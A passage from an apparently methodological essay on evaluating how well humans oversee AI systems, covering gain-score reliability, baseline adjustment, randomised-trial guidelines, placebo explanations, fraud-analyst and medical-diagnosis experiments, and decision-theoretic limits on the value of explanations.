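| Both | 26.3% | 0.4% |

The comparison with the control group is convincing evidence that coaching worked, but the percentages don't show that it worked for about a fifth of people and failed for the rest. If coaching had raised every participant's score by the same amount, equal to about 1.2 standard errors of a change, around 22% would still have crossed the line because of chance variation in their scores. The proportion of "responders" depends on how noisy the test is as well as on how many people respond. A wider spread of gains in the treated group, such as the one Mahjabin and Baten found, is better evidence that people benefited by different amounts.

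The index also doesn't identify the cause of a change, which may be practice or regression to the mean. Its result depends on how the researcher estimates measurement error. Mahjabin and Baten estimated it from how consistently people answered the six items of their questionnaire on a single occasion. This gave a standard error of 0.398 points for a change and a threshold of about 0.78, by which 14.5% of treated participants and 4.5% of controls reliably improved. But changes in the control group had a standard deviation of only 0.34, so an estimate based on them would have lowered the threshold and counted more people in both groups as improved.

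An organisation that certifies overseers, however, mainly needs to know how well they judge, and only secondarily how much a tool has improved them. Reviewers differ widely in ability on at least one task where they check an AI system's work, confirming the matches that a facial-recognition program suggests. Police often have a person do this. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared human and algorithmic judgements of how similar faces look. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), nearly 4,000 people took a standard face-recognition test, and their ability varied widely. The Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* reports that people who recognise faces well matched the algorithms' judgements at least 15 percent more often,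 depending on the algorithm.

David Dobolyi, the study's lead author, concluded that organisations need "a measure of how good a person is at this task", just as they need one for an AI model. That seems right, but a person can agree with an algorithm and still decide wrongly. The researchers did not test whether good recognisers catch more of an algorithm's mistakes, or measure how much anyone gained from a tool.

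Large differences in ability make it easier to certify people, but not to measure their gains. If the standard deviation of true ability in the running example were 16 points instead of 8, the reliability of a single 20-case score would rise from 0.39 to about 0.72, while the reliability of the gain would stay at 0.11. With the original numbers, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 90 cases for the score with the tool, and about 640 cases in each condition for the gain. An employer who wants to know whether someone can be trusted to review an agent's actions with the tool should test them with the tool, and does not need to calculate a gain.

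### Gains or adjusted final scores

In a randomised study with a pre-test, researchers can compare the groups' average gains or their final scores adjusted for pre-test scores. Cronbach and Furby preferred adjustment. A recent experiment on how people learn from AI shows how much the choice can matter.

In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) asked 300 novices to judge the probability that a pictured white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. In phase 1, participants judged 100 cells and learned the truth after each one. In phase 2, they saw an AI model's prediction after each judgement, and in phase 3 they worked without the AI or any feedback. The researchers randomly assigned 100 people to each of three versions of the same model, which was about 94% accurate. One group saw the model's original probabilities,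 which were more cautious than its accuracy warranted. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0 or 1, and the third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

The main outcome was calibration error, which is zero when events that a person calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. It fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the original probabilities, stayed at 0.067 in the label group, and rose from 0.062 to 0.068 in the recalibrated group. Hegeman and colleagues compared changes from phase 1 to phase 3. Their published averages and variances allow a rough adjusted comparison, because they imply that a person's calibration errors in the two phases correlate at about 0.66. If one group starts 0.010 higher than another, we should expect it to finish about 0.0066 higher even if the treatment has no effect.

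The table compares the original-probability group with the label group. Its second outcome is bias, which is positive when people rate blasts as too unlikely overall and negative when they rate them as too likely.

| Outcome | Gap in phase 1 | Gap in phase 3 | Phase 3 gap adjusted for phase 1 | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | −0.004 | −0.026 | about −0.023 | −0.021 |
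| Bias | +0.057 | −0.057 | between −0.057 and −0.125 | −0.125 |

The choice of method makes little difference for calibration error because the groups started out almost equal. Seeing the cautious probabilities reduced the error by about a third, whichever method is used. The 95% interval for the difference in change between the groups is −0.034 to −0.008.

For bias it matters a lot. The difference in change has an interval from −0.217 to −0.022, which excludes zero, and a reader might conclude that the original probabilities were better at curing bias. But the group that saw them had started with more bias to cure. In phase 3 none of the three groups was clearly biased in either direction, and the group with the largest change ended slightly further from zero than the others. Hegeman and colleagues themselves warn that the difference may partly reflect where the groups began. (Their text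 describes the starting gap of 0.057 as one with the recalibrated group, but their tables show that it was with the label group.)

Because the researchers assigned people at random, any gap between the groups in phase 1 is due to chance, including chance errors in the phase 1 scores. As in the example of Lord's paradox, comparing gains subtracts the whole gap, while adjustment subtracts only the part that usually persists. When the gap is due to chance, adjustment therefore subtracts the right amount on average. Adjustment is also more precise. If scores are equally spread out in both phases and c is the correlation between them, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to 2(1 − c) for gains, 1 − c² for adjusted scores, and 1 for final scores compared without the baseline.

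| Correlation between baseline and final score | Comparing gains | Adjusting for baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (two 20-case tests in the running example) | 1.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.66 (calibration error) | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 (the humility questionnaire, control group) | 0.20 | 0.19 |

When the correlation is below 0.5, subtracting the baseline is worse than throwing it away, since it adds more noise than it removes. Short tests of oversight will often fall in this range. At 0.66, a study that compares gains needs about 20% more people than one that adjusts. When the correlation is very high the two methods nearly coincide, as they did for Mahjabin and Baten, whose estimated effect was 0.187 points with a standard error of 0.040 from gains, and 0.194 with a standard error of 0.037 after adjustment. (The adjusted model also took account of personality and the length of the conversation, so the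 baseline may not deserve all the credit for the extra precision.)

Adjusting for the baseline should be the default in a randomised study with separate groups. It also works when the baseline and outcome are different kinds of test, where subtracting one from the other would make no sense. In the calibration experiment, only phase 1 gave feedback, so a group's change from phase 1 to phase 3 mixes learning with the loss of feedback. Only comparisons between groups can isolate the effect of the AI display.

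Gains are the better choice when the same people work both with and without the tool, in balanced order, because the difference between a person's two scores then directly compares the two conditions. As Lord's paradox showed, they can also be right when the question is about change, or when real differences between groups would have persisted anyway. Researchers should choose before they see the data. In the calibration experiment, a researcher who chose afterwards could have reported a clear effect on bias by comparing changes, or no clear effect by comparing the phase 3 scores.

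## The view that only a randomised trial on real oversight work will do

On the strictest view, only randomised trials count as good evidence, and only if they use the people, cases and stakes of the real job. No single paper defends the whole view. The most detailed guide to running the trials is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 workshop paper on experiments in which researchers randomly give people different access to an AI system and measure how their performance changes. The demand for realism comes mainly from researchers in explainable machine learning, including Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024).

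The argument for randomising is that decisions about deployment and safety depend on a tool's effects. As Lord's paradox showed, scores alone can't establish those effects when teams choose their own tools. The guidelines do not cover observational studies and other designs, which some organisations may find more feasible, but they do not call trials the only useful evidence.

### What the guidelines require

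The guidelines are based on five principles. Four come from Shadish, Cook and Campbell's standard textbook on experiments, and the fifth comes from the open-science movement.

| Principle | Question | How an oversight study could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the score measure the ability that matters? | It measures how well reviewers predict the AI, but the claim is about how well they judge it |
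| Internal validity | Did the tool cause the difference? | Reviewers in the group without AI secretly consult a chatbot |
| External validity | For which people, tasks and systems does the result hold? | Students judge simple cases, and the researchers draw conclusions about professionals |
| Statistical conclusion validity | Is the numerical evidence strong enough? | The study has too few reviewers to detect a plausible effect |
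| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can other people check and repeat the work? | Nobody recorded which version of the model the reviewers used |

Strength on one principle can't make up for weakness on another. For example, a flawlessly run experiment with a badly chosen outcome measure gives "a credible answer to the wrong question".

The paper turns these principles into 33 guidelines. Researchers should register their plans in advance and keep the AI model fixed during the study. The control group should get a placeholder interface with the same layout but the AI features switched off, because otherwise researchers could mistake the effect of a better screen design for the effect of a better AI. Researchers should log who used the tool, but the main analysis should keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who ignored the tool. Graders should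 not know which group a participant's work came from.

For new claims about the effects of AI, the guidelines recommend a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the tool had no effect.) The stated reasons are that early studies in a young field set precedents, and that researchers can analyse the same data in many ways until something looks significant. Replications and very large registered studies may use a looser threshold. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.35 standard deviations, which is in the range the guidelines suggest planning for, a study with two separate groups needs about 220 people in each group at the 0.005 threshold, compared with about 130 at the usual one.

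There is also a template for reporting results. For the consent ledger of Hossain and colleagues, it would give something like this: among volunteers reviewing an agent's requests, assignment to the ledger changed approvals of violating requests by an estimated −7.9 percentage points (95% interval −19.7 to +3.8), compared with the same facts in chronological order, over twelve requests; claims about other people, tasks or agents need more evidence. The sentence is clumsy, but a writer who has to state the comparison cannot claim simply that the ledger works.

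The guidelines are untested, as the paper says. No one has yet piloted them or checked whether studies that follow them are better than studies that don't. Researchers in medicine and psychology have used most of the components for decades, but not in this combination or with the adaptations to AI.

### Why easier tasks mislead

Professional reviewers are expensive, so researchers often use a *proxy task*, an easier task that they hope will predict the results of the real one. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a proxy task does this, using 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was wrong about a quarter of the time. In the proxy experiment, people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the second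 experiment, other people saw the AI's answer and decided for themselves whether the fat content was above that percentage.

Both experiments used two kinds of explanation. One showed four plates that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. People predicting the AI's decisions preferred and trusted the similar plates more. People making their own decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, but they recognised more of the AI's errors with the similar plates. A design team that relied on these decision-makers' preferences would have chosen the worse display for catching errors. Ratings from the prediction task happened to favour the better display, but the two sets of ratings contradict each other, so neither is a reliable guide to which display helps people catch errors.

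Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ in how much attention they demand. Predicting an AI's output from its explanation requires reading the explanation, but a person making a decision can skip it, and many will because careful thought takes effort. They also had some participants think aloud while deciding, and suspected that this made them think harder than usual. A realistic task can therefore still give unrealistic results if the measurement changes how people work.

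Realism is also a matter of degree. The food experiment counts as a decision task compared with the prediction task, but Amarasinghe and colleagues list it among studies that recruited online workers for convenience instead of real users.

### What to compare the tool with

Even a perfectly randomised trial on real work answers only the question that its comparison group allows.

| Comparison group | What the difference estimates |
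|---|---|
| People working without AI | The combined effect of the AI's advice and its explanation |
| People who see the AI's advice without an explanation | The effect of adding the explanation |
| People who see the advice with an empty "placebo" explanation | The effect of the explanation's content, apart from the effect of having something extra to look at |
| People with a simpler rival tool | The advantage of the new tool over a cheaper one |
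| The AI's answers with no human review | What the person adds |

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a 2018 trial with a missing comparison group. Five anaesthetists used past surgical records to predict which patients would run short of oxygen, and they did better with an AI that explained its predictions than with no AI. No group saw the AI's predictions without the explanations, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions.

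Placebo explanations are less common. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports an experiment that used them with 796 online workers. Each worker saw ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices, and judged which model in each pair would be more accurate in practice. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings. Both predicted New York prices, so the New York model was always the right choice.

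Bar charts showed how much weight each model gave to features such as the number of bedrooms. Some workers saw bars from ridge or lasso regression, two simple kinds of model whose weights people can read directly. Others saw bars from SHAP, a popular method that divides a complex model's prediction among its inputs. The placebo group saw bars with random lengths.

| Source of the bars | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, eight more features |
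|---|---|---|
| Random (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Random bars contain no information, so people should have been right half the time, but with the larger set of features they were right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people ignored the bars and picked the model with the lower displayed error, although the instructions told them not to rely on it. Doing so would have been right in five cases out of ten with the smaller set and six out of ten with the larger one, almost exactly matching the placebo group's results.

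The real explanations look less helpful when compared with the placebo instead of chance. On the larger set of features, SHAP seems to add 19.5 points over chance but adds only 9.3 over the placebo. Ridge regression did 13.5 points worse than random bars on the same set, so a real explanation can be worse than a meaningless one. The ten pairs of models also differed greatly in difficulty, so the ranking may not hold for other pairs. The researchers acknowledge that they measured only whether novices can tell which of two models is more accurate, which is a different task from judging an individual output.

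A rival tool can be as simple as asking the AI. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied *scalable oversight*, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It compared structured ways of checking an AI's answers with *open consultation*, in which the AI gives the answer it favours and argues for it. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

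In the first study, 192 online participants each answered four questions before and after a conversation with the AI. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This group finished with 73% correct and the other with 69%, but the planned analysis found no clear evidence that the arguments made people improve more. People who had read both arguments did better on questions that the AI got wrong, which is the result an overseer would most want. However, this finding came from an exploratory analysis and did not recur in the second study, which used a different method.

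The choice of comparison matters here too. Participants' first guesses were 55% correct and their final answers 71%, so consultation looks like a great success. But people who simply accepted every answer from the AI would have scored 75%. (A meta-analysis of 106 experiments likewise found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.)

The second study gave people a much better chance. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw the AI's answer and reasoning, and half also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. The group with the list scored 73%, and the group without it scored 74%. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +1 points for the effect of the list, so any benefit was probably tiny, at least for these people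 and questions. Experts who reviewed the lists thought that only about 40% of the suggestions would help a non-expert, which may fully explain the result.

Doing research also made participants more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. A separate group of ten people who did their research without AI scored the same 73%. They were not randomly assigned, and with so few people the margin of error is about 9 points, but the result is a reason to include a larger, randomised group without AI in the next study.

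Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from a more optimistic 2022 study, in which people with an AI assistant did better than both unaided people and the AI alone. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right when they questioned the AI at length. The researchers suspect that people often answered from their own knowledge when they had it and deferred to the AI when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know things the AI doesn't, so its success is weak evidence that people can spot the mistakes of an AI that knows more than they do.

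### Fraud detection with professional analysts

Amarasinghe and colleagues set four requirements for testing whether an explanation is useful in practice. The study needs the real task, with a measure of success that reflects the organisation's goals; real data from that setting; real users with expertise in the work; and a sound basis for inference, including suitable comparison groups, enough cases and an appropriate analysis. They then tried to meet all four at an online retailer that used AI to score orders for fraud risk. The retailer automatically approved orders with low scores and declined those with high ones. Human analysts reviewed most of the orders in between.

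Their experiment revised an earlier one at the same company. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave fraud analysts the order data alone, then added the AI's score, and then added an explanation. The analysts were most accurate with the data alone. Their accuracy fell when they also saw the score, and explanations recovered part of the loss. But half of the orders in that experiment were fraudulent, far more than in real work, and the accuracy measure counted all mistakes equally, regardless of their cost.

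In the new experiment, the same three professional analysts judged different orders, 15% of them fraudulent, as in their normal work. They could approve an order, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, an option the first experiment had left out. Each of the seven conditions had 500 orders. Three used real explanation methods (TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME), which highlighted the six features that most influenced the score. Two used placebos, one highlighting random features and the other showing plainly irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

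The main measure was *Percent Dollar Regret*, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. With the values that the researchers chose after analysing the data and consulting the analysts, it works out as

regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate orders blocked + 3 × value of fraudulent orders approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate orders)

The 4 stands for the sale itself plus future purchases worth three times as much. Blocking a legitimate order carries a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the order's value. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value, because the retailer loses the goods, refunds the cardholder, pays fees and may attract more fraud. For a $100 order, blocking a good one therefore costs $80 on average and approving a bad one costs $300.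 The researchers assumed that escalating an order leads to the right decision after a ten-minute delay.

| What analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and AI score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
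| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

Explanations did not significantly change regret, accuracy or the rate of escalation compared with the score alone. The placebos gave similar results. TreeSHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per order, and TreeInterpreter by about 14. The analysts felt more confident with real explanations than with meaningless ones, so they did notice the difference, but their decisions were no better. In interviews afterwards, they asked for explanations that referred to past decisions and a display that directed them to the relevant data.

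The choice of measure matters, because LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret in the table. An analyst who approved every order without looking at it would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. That analyst's regret would have been about 13% if fraudulent and legitimate orders were worth the same on average.

This is the most realistic of the experiments discussed here, but its failure to find a benefit does not show that there is none. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent orders, so the share of fraud caught in each has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The drop from 49% with the score to about 39% with real explanations could be chance or serious harm. The slowdowns had p-values of 0.01 and 0.03, which would not meet the 0.005 threshold in the guidelines.

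The researchers also randomised orders rather than analysts, and all three analysts went through the stages in the same sequence, so practice may account for some of the 28 seconds they saved when the score was added. Practice can't explain why they slowed down again when explanations were added, but an unfamiliar display might. TreeSHAP was the first type of explanation they saw and the slowest, while the placebos came last.

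Amarasinghe and colleagues present the contrast with the earlier study as a lesson in how much small design choices matter. But they changed the fraud rate, the measure, the options and the number of orders together, so it is hard to say which change was responsible. The measure alone can't explain the contrast, because the score lowered plain accuracy in the first study and raised it in the second. The fraud rate alone doesn't seem to explain it either. If half of the orders in the second study had been fraudulent and the analysts had made errors at the same rates, their accuracy would have been about 65% with the data alone, 69% with the score, and 64% to 65% with real explanations. The score would still have helped, and the explanations would have cancelled that benefit. With three analysts, part of the difference may be noise.

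### Results that the setting creates

Many experiments ask people for 20 to 50 judgements in one sitting. Tired or bored participants may stop checking the AI, and researchers may then mistake this for a general tendency to over-rely on machines. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having 47 participants guess the occupations of 50 people from short biographies. An AI suggested an answer each time and was wrong once in every block of five. Some participants did all 50 in one session, and others did ten short sessions at least an hour apart.

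In the single session, the share of people who accepted the AI's wrong answer rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or roughly 13 points from the first block to the last. Participants also worked faster and agreed with the AI more. The ten short sessions did not clearly solve the problem. Over-reliance also rose in them when the AI explained its answers and fell slightly when it didn't, though with about a dozen people per condition, this difference may be chance. Participants also found the short sessions annoying, so they may not have got the rest that the researchers intended.

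Zhang and colleagues point out that people may come to trust an AI more over time, however the work is divided. In that case the rise would be a real feature of oversight. Some real reviewers, such as fraud analysts, also judge one case after another, so a short experiment could misrepresent their work. It makes sense to match the length of the study to the job and to report the error-catching rate early and late in the session as well as the average.

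A longer series also lets researchers study what happens when an AI gets worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but had scripted its advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and then none.

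Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so participants caught 58% of its errors there. Only 12.5% mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. This requirement, called *cognitive forcing*, did not protect people from bad advice as researchers had expected. In the last block, this group scored 52% after seeing the advice, compared with 65% for the group that saw the advice first. Their first answers had not become significantly less accurate, but many of them switched from correct answers to the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell faster than their trust in the AI.

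Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that the blocks always came in the same order, and that the last one also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. They intended the mismatch as an extra warning sign, but it makes the cause of the final drop in performance less certain. The mismatch is probably not the main cause, because participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice saw the same mismatched pictures and did about as well as before until the advice appeared. The most worrying finding therefore comes from the part of the trial that was not randomised, but it is credible because the researchers measured unaided performance on the same recordings. A stronger trial would start the malfunction at a different, randomly chosen point for each physician.

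The AI's total failure is also an extreme case, and people in a laboratory have no patient in front of them and no colleague to ask. Still, a trial with a reliable AI could not have revealed the problem, because an overseer has almost no errors to catch when only one recommendation in ten is wrong, as in the first block.

Participants in online experiments may also use an AI of their own, which could spoil a comparison with people who supposedly work without AI. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with their records on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Of these users, 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. Just 5% of the 408 users accounted for 64% of the assisted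 submissions.

At that rate the effect is negligible. If 1% of the supposedly unaided group worked with an equally good AI, a true benefit of 10 points would be measured as 9.9. At 10%, it would be measured as 9. Depending on the task, contamination can also make the benefit look larger. It is probably more common than average in oversight experiments, because AI assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies. The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, for example, recruited through Prolific, took about an hour and paid £18. Sehgal and colleagues also counted only ChatGPT, although most of these people used other AI services too.

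Researchers can't count on payment rules to prevent this. Among submissions where participants used AI even though the instructions clearly prohibited it, 60 had a recorded payment decision, and researchers approved all of them. About half of all assisted submissions involved ratings or multiple-choice answers, which Prolific's AI detector does not check. Screen recordings, which Recchia and colleagues required in their second study, are a better safeguard but expensive.

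### Cost and speed

Realism and randomisation can conflict. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts because no more were available for the retailer's system, and randomly dividing three people cannot make the groups alike. Studies with larger samples usually recruit students, freelancers or online workers, which makes the work less realistic. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that some teams will struggle to meet its demands, but argues against a lighter version because strength in one kind of validity does not make up for a gap in another.

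Trials are also slow. Schlicker and colleagues finished collecting data in May 2024 and published in November 2026. Recchia and colleagues tested AI models from 2023 and published in 2025. Under the guidelines, researchers should record the exact version of the model, so readers can see which model a result applies to, but the result can still be out of date.

How much this matters depends on the finding. A newer model might well write better research suggestions than the ones that failed to help the freelancers, so that result could soon be out of date. The heart-sound trial used scripted advice, and its main finding is about how physicians respond to a system they believe is accurate. A better model would not obviously change that response, and its errors might be harder to notice because they would be rarer.

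A full trial is the right standard for a claim that a tool improves real oversight, but demanding one for every new display would be wasteful. Under the guidelines, researchers should state whether a trial is a proof of concept or a test of effectiveness, which allows for cheaper studies early on. A proxy task that forces people to read an explanation gives it an unusually good chance to help, so if people still can't use it, a trial with busy professionals is unlikely to be worth the money.

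## The view that gains must be compared with what was possible

A trial can show that a tool made no difference without showing why. When explanations failed to help the retailer's fraud analysts, the explanations may have been poor, or the analysts may have had little to gain from any explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End*, by Guo, Ustun and Hullman, argues that researchers should calculate the largest possible gain before running a trial, then compare the observed gain with that maximum.

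Their method comes from statistical decision theory and starts by writing the task as a *decision problem* with four parts. For someone who reviews an agent's requests, the actions are to approve or refuse. The states are what the reviewer can't be sure of, which here is whether the request breaks the user's rules. The payoff is a score for each combination of action and state, and the prior is how common each state is. Researchers also need past cases that pair what the reviewer sees with the true state.

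Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI help. Of these, 39 concluded that people's decisions were flawed, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best decision. Participants who don't know how researchers will score them have to guess, so they may end up solving different problems. Hullman and colleagues also argue that a decision should be judged by what the person could have known. Someone who takes an umbrella because a reliable forecast predicted rain has not made a mistake if it stays dry.

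### Three values of an explanation

The framework compares people with an ideal reasoner, who notices everything, knows exactly how likely each state is given what they see, and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The *rational baseline* is what this reasoner would score without seeing the individual case, by choosing one action and sticking to it:

R(∅) = max over actions a of E[u(a, s)]

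Here u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in state s, and E is the average over states. The *rational benchmark* is the reasoner's score after seeing the features X of each case:

R(X) = average over cases x of { max over actions a of E[u(a, s) given x] }

Nobody who sees only X can beat this benchmark on average. Guo and colleagues use these quantities to define three estimands.

| Estimand | Definition | Question |
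|---|---|---|
| Theoretical value | R(X) − R(∅) | How much is it worth to tell one case from another? |
| Human-complementary value | R(A, X) − R(A) | How much of that is missing from people's current decisions, A? |
| Behavioural value | B(with) − B(without) | How much does the explanation change people's actual average score, B? |

Suppose reviewers handle 100 requests to send files, 40 of which break the rules, and score one point for each correct decision. The relevant facts in the log are whether the file contains raw invoice rows and whether the recipient is outside the company.

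| File | Recipient | Requests | Violations | Better action | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rows | Outside | 30 | 27 | Refuse | 27 |
| Raw rows | Inside | 20 | 4 | Approve | 16 |
| Summary | Outside | 30 | 6 | Approve | 24 |
| Summary | Inside | 20 | 3 | Approve | 17 |
| **All** | | 100 | 40 | | 84 |

Someone who approves everything gets 60 right, so the baseline is 60%. The benchmark is 84%, and the theoretical value is 24 points.

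Now suppose reviewers look only at the recipient, refusing every outside request and approving the rest. They get 33 of the 60 outside requests right and 33 of the 40 inside ones, or 66% in total. An ideal reasoner who saw only their decisions could do no better than copy them, so R(A) is also 66%. An ideal reasoner who also saw the log would reach 84%, so the human-complementary value is 18 points.

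The tool is a line above each request that shows whether the file contains raw rows. Half of the reviewers start combining the two facts and reach 84%, while the other half ignore the line and stay at 66%. The average is 75%, so the behavioural value is 9 points. That is half of the 18 points available, and a better display or some training might add the rest.

In this example the human-complementary value equals the *headroom*, the difference between people's current score and the best score that the available information allows, but the two can differ. A reviewer who confused the two buttons and so reversed every decision would have very large headroom, but the human-complementary value would be zero if the reversed decisions already contained everything useful in the log.

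If violations were rarer, there might be nothing to gain. Suppose that only 10 of the 100 requests break the rules, 8 of them among the 30 that send raw rows outside. Even these 30 are mostly harmless, so with one point per correct decision an ideal reasoner approves everything and scores 90% with or without the log. The theoretical value is zero, and no tool could pass a trial on this task by beating 90%. (Reviewers who score below the baseline can still improve. For them, the behavioural value can even exceed the theoretical value.)

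Values measured on real tasks vary widely. In an earlier version of the paper, knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material would reduce an ideal reasoner's average error in predicting its price by 24.2 percentage points. If the reasoner already had a person's estimate, the same facts would reduce the error by only 9 points, because people's estimates already reflected much of this information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports a task where an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the possible value and people's unaided decisions about 15%. The decisions of people who saw the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions themselves. A related paper, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), suggests designing explanations to draw attention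 to information that the AI's predictions reflect but people's decisions don't.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

The paper's central result, Proposition 1, is that an explanation computed from the input and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both:

R(X, prediction, explanation) = R(X, prediction)

The proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. The idea is that anyone who has the input and the prediction, and knows how the explanation is computed, could compute it themselves, so the explanation can't help them distinguish two cases that looked the same without it. In the example, the line about raw rows repeats a fact from the log, so the ideal reasoner scores 84% with or without it.

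The explanation may still contain useful information. Someone who saw only the line about raw rows could score 72% by refusing the 50 requests with raw rows (31 correct) and approving the other 50 (41 correct). The paper calls the 12 points above the baseline the explanation's *independent value* and the remaining 12 points up to the benchmark its *contextual value*. In an example with chest X-rays, similar past cases had a higher independent value than the feature scores from LIME and SHAP, but all of them offered much less than the full patient data.

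By the same reasoning, the AI's prediction is also worthless to an ideal reasoner who has all of the model's inputs. People do benefit from predictions, which shows that they fall well short of this ideal. Guo and colleagues conclude that expecting an explanation to help means assuming that people don't fully use the information they have. Some people perceive the features imprecisely, and an explanation can make the relevant ones easier to use. Others judge the probabilities well but choose carelessly, and may benefit from a way to check the AI's answer. People who know nothing about how the features relate to the truth have no basis for judging an explanation, so they need direct information such as the probability that the AI is right.

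The consent ledger of Hossain and colleagues contains the same facts as the chronological list, so an ideal reasoner would do no better with the ledger. Any advantage it has over the list must therefore come from making those facts easier to use. This argument doesn't apply to the comparison with the bare prompt, because reviewers who saw only the prompt lacked some of the facts.

It also assumes unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that standard information theory makes the same assumption when it implies that processing data can't create information, and develops a measure for observers with limited computation. A reviewer with one minute to read a thousand-line log is such an observer, so a correct summary can be as useful to them as new information, even though it follows entirely from the log.

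### A poor tool or an unpromising task

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to two earlier experiments. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), workers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. The published averages are enough to put rough bounds on the framework's quantities.

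In the hotel experiment, 80 people per condition judged 20 reviews each. Half the reviews in the dataset were fake, so the baseline is 50%. The AI model was 87% accurate from the text alone, so an ideal reasoner with the same text must score at least 87%. People alone scored 51.1%, and those who saw the AI's answer scored 61.9%. Adding two similar reviews raised this to 69.7%, and adding a heatmap of the words that mattered most to the model raised it to 72.5%.

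In the beer experiment, about 100 people in each condition judged 50 reviews. People alone scored 82%, the AI 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89%. People who also saw highlighted words scored 88%. Bansal and colleagues chose only unambiguous reviews, so the benchmark may be close to 100%. The table is based on the assumption that about half of the beer reviews were positive.

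| | Fake hotel reviews | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | 50% | about 50% |
| People with AI's answer, no explanation | 61.9% | 89% |
| Rational benchmark | at least 87% | at most 100% |
| Human-complementary value | at least 25 points | at most 11 points |
| Behavioural value of the highlighted words | +10.6 points | −1 point |

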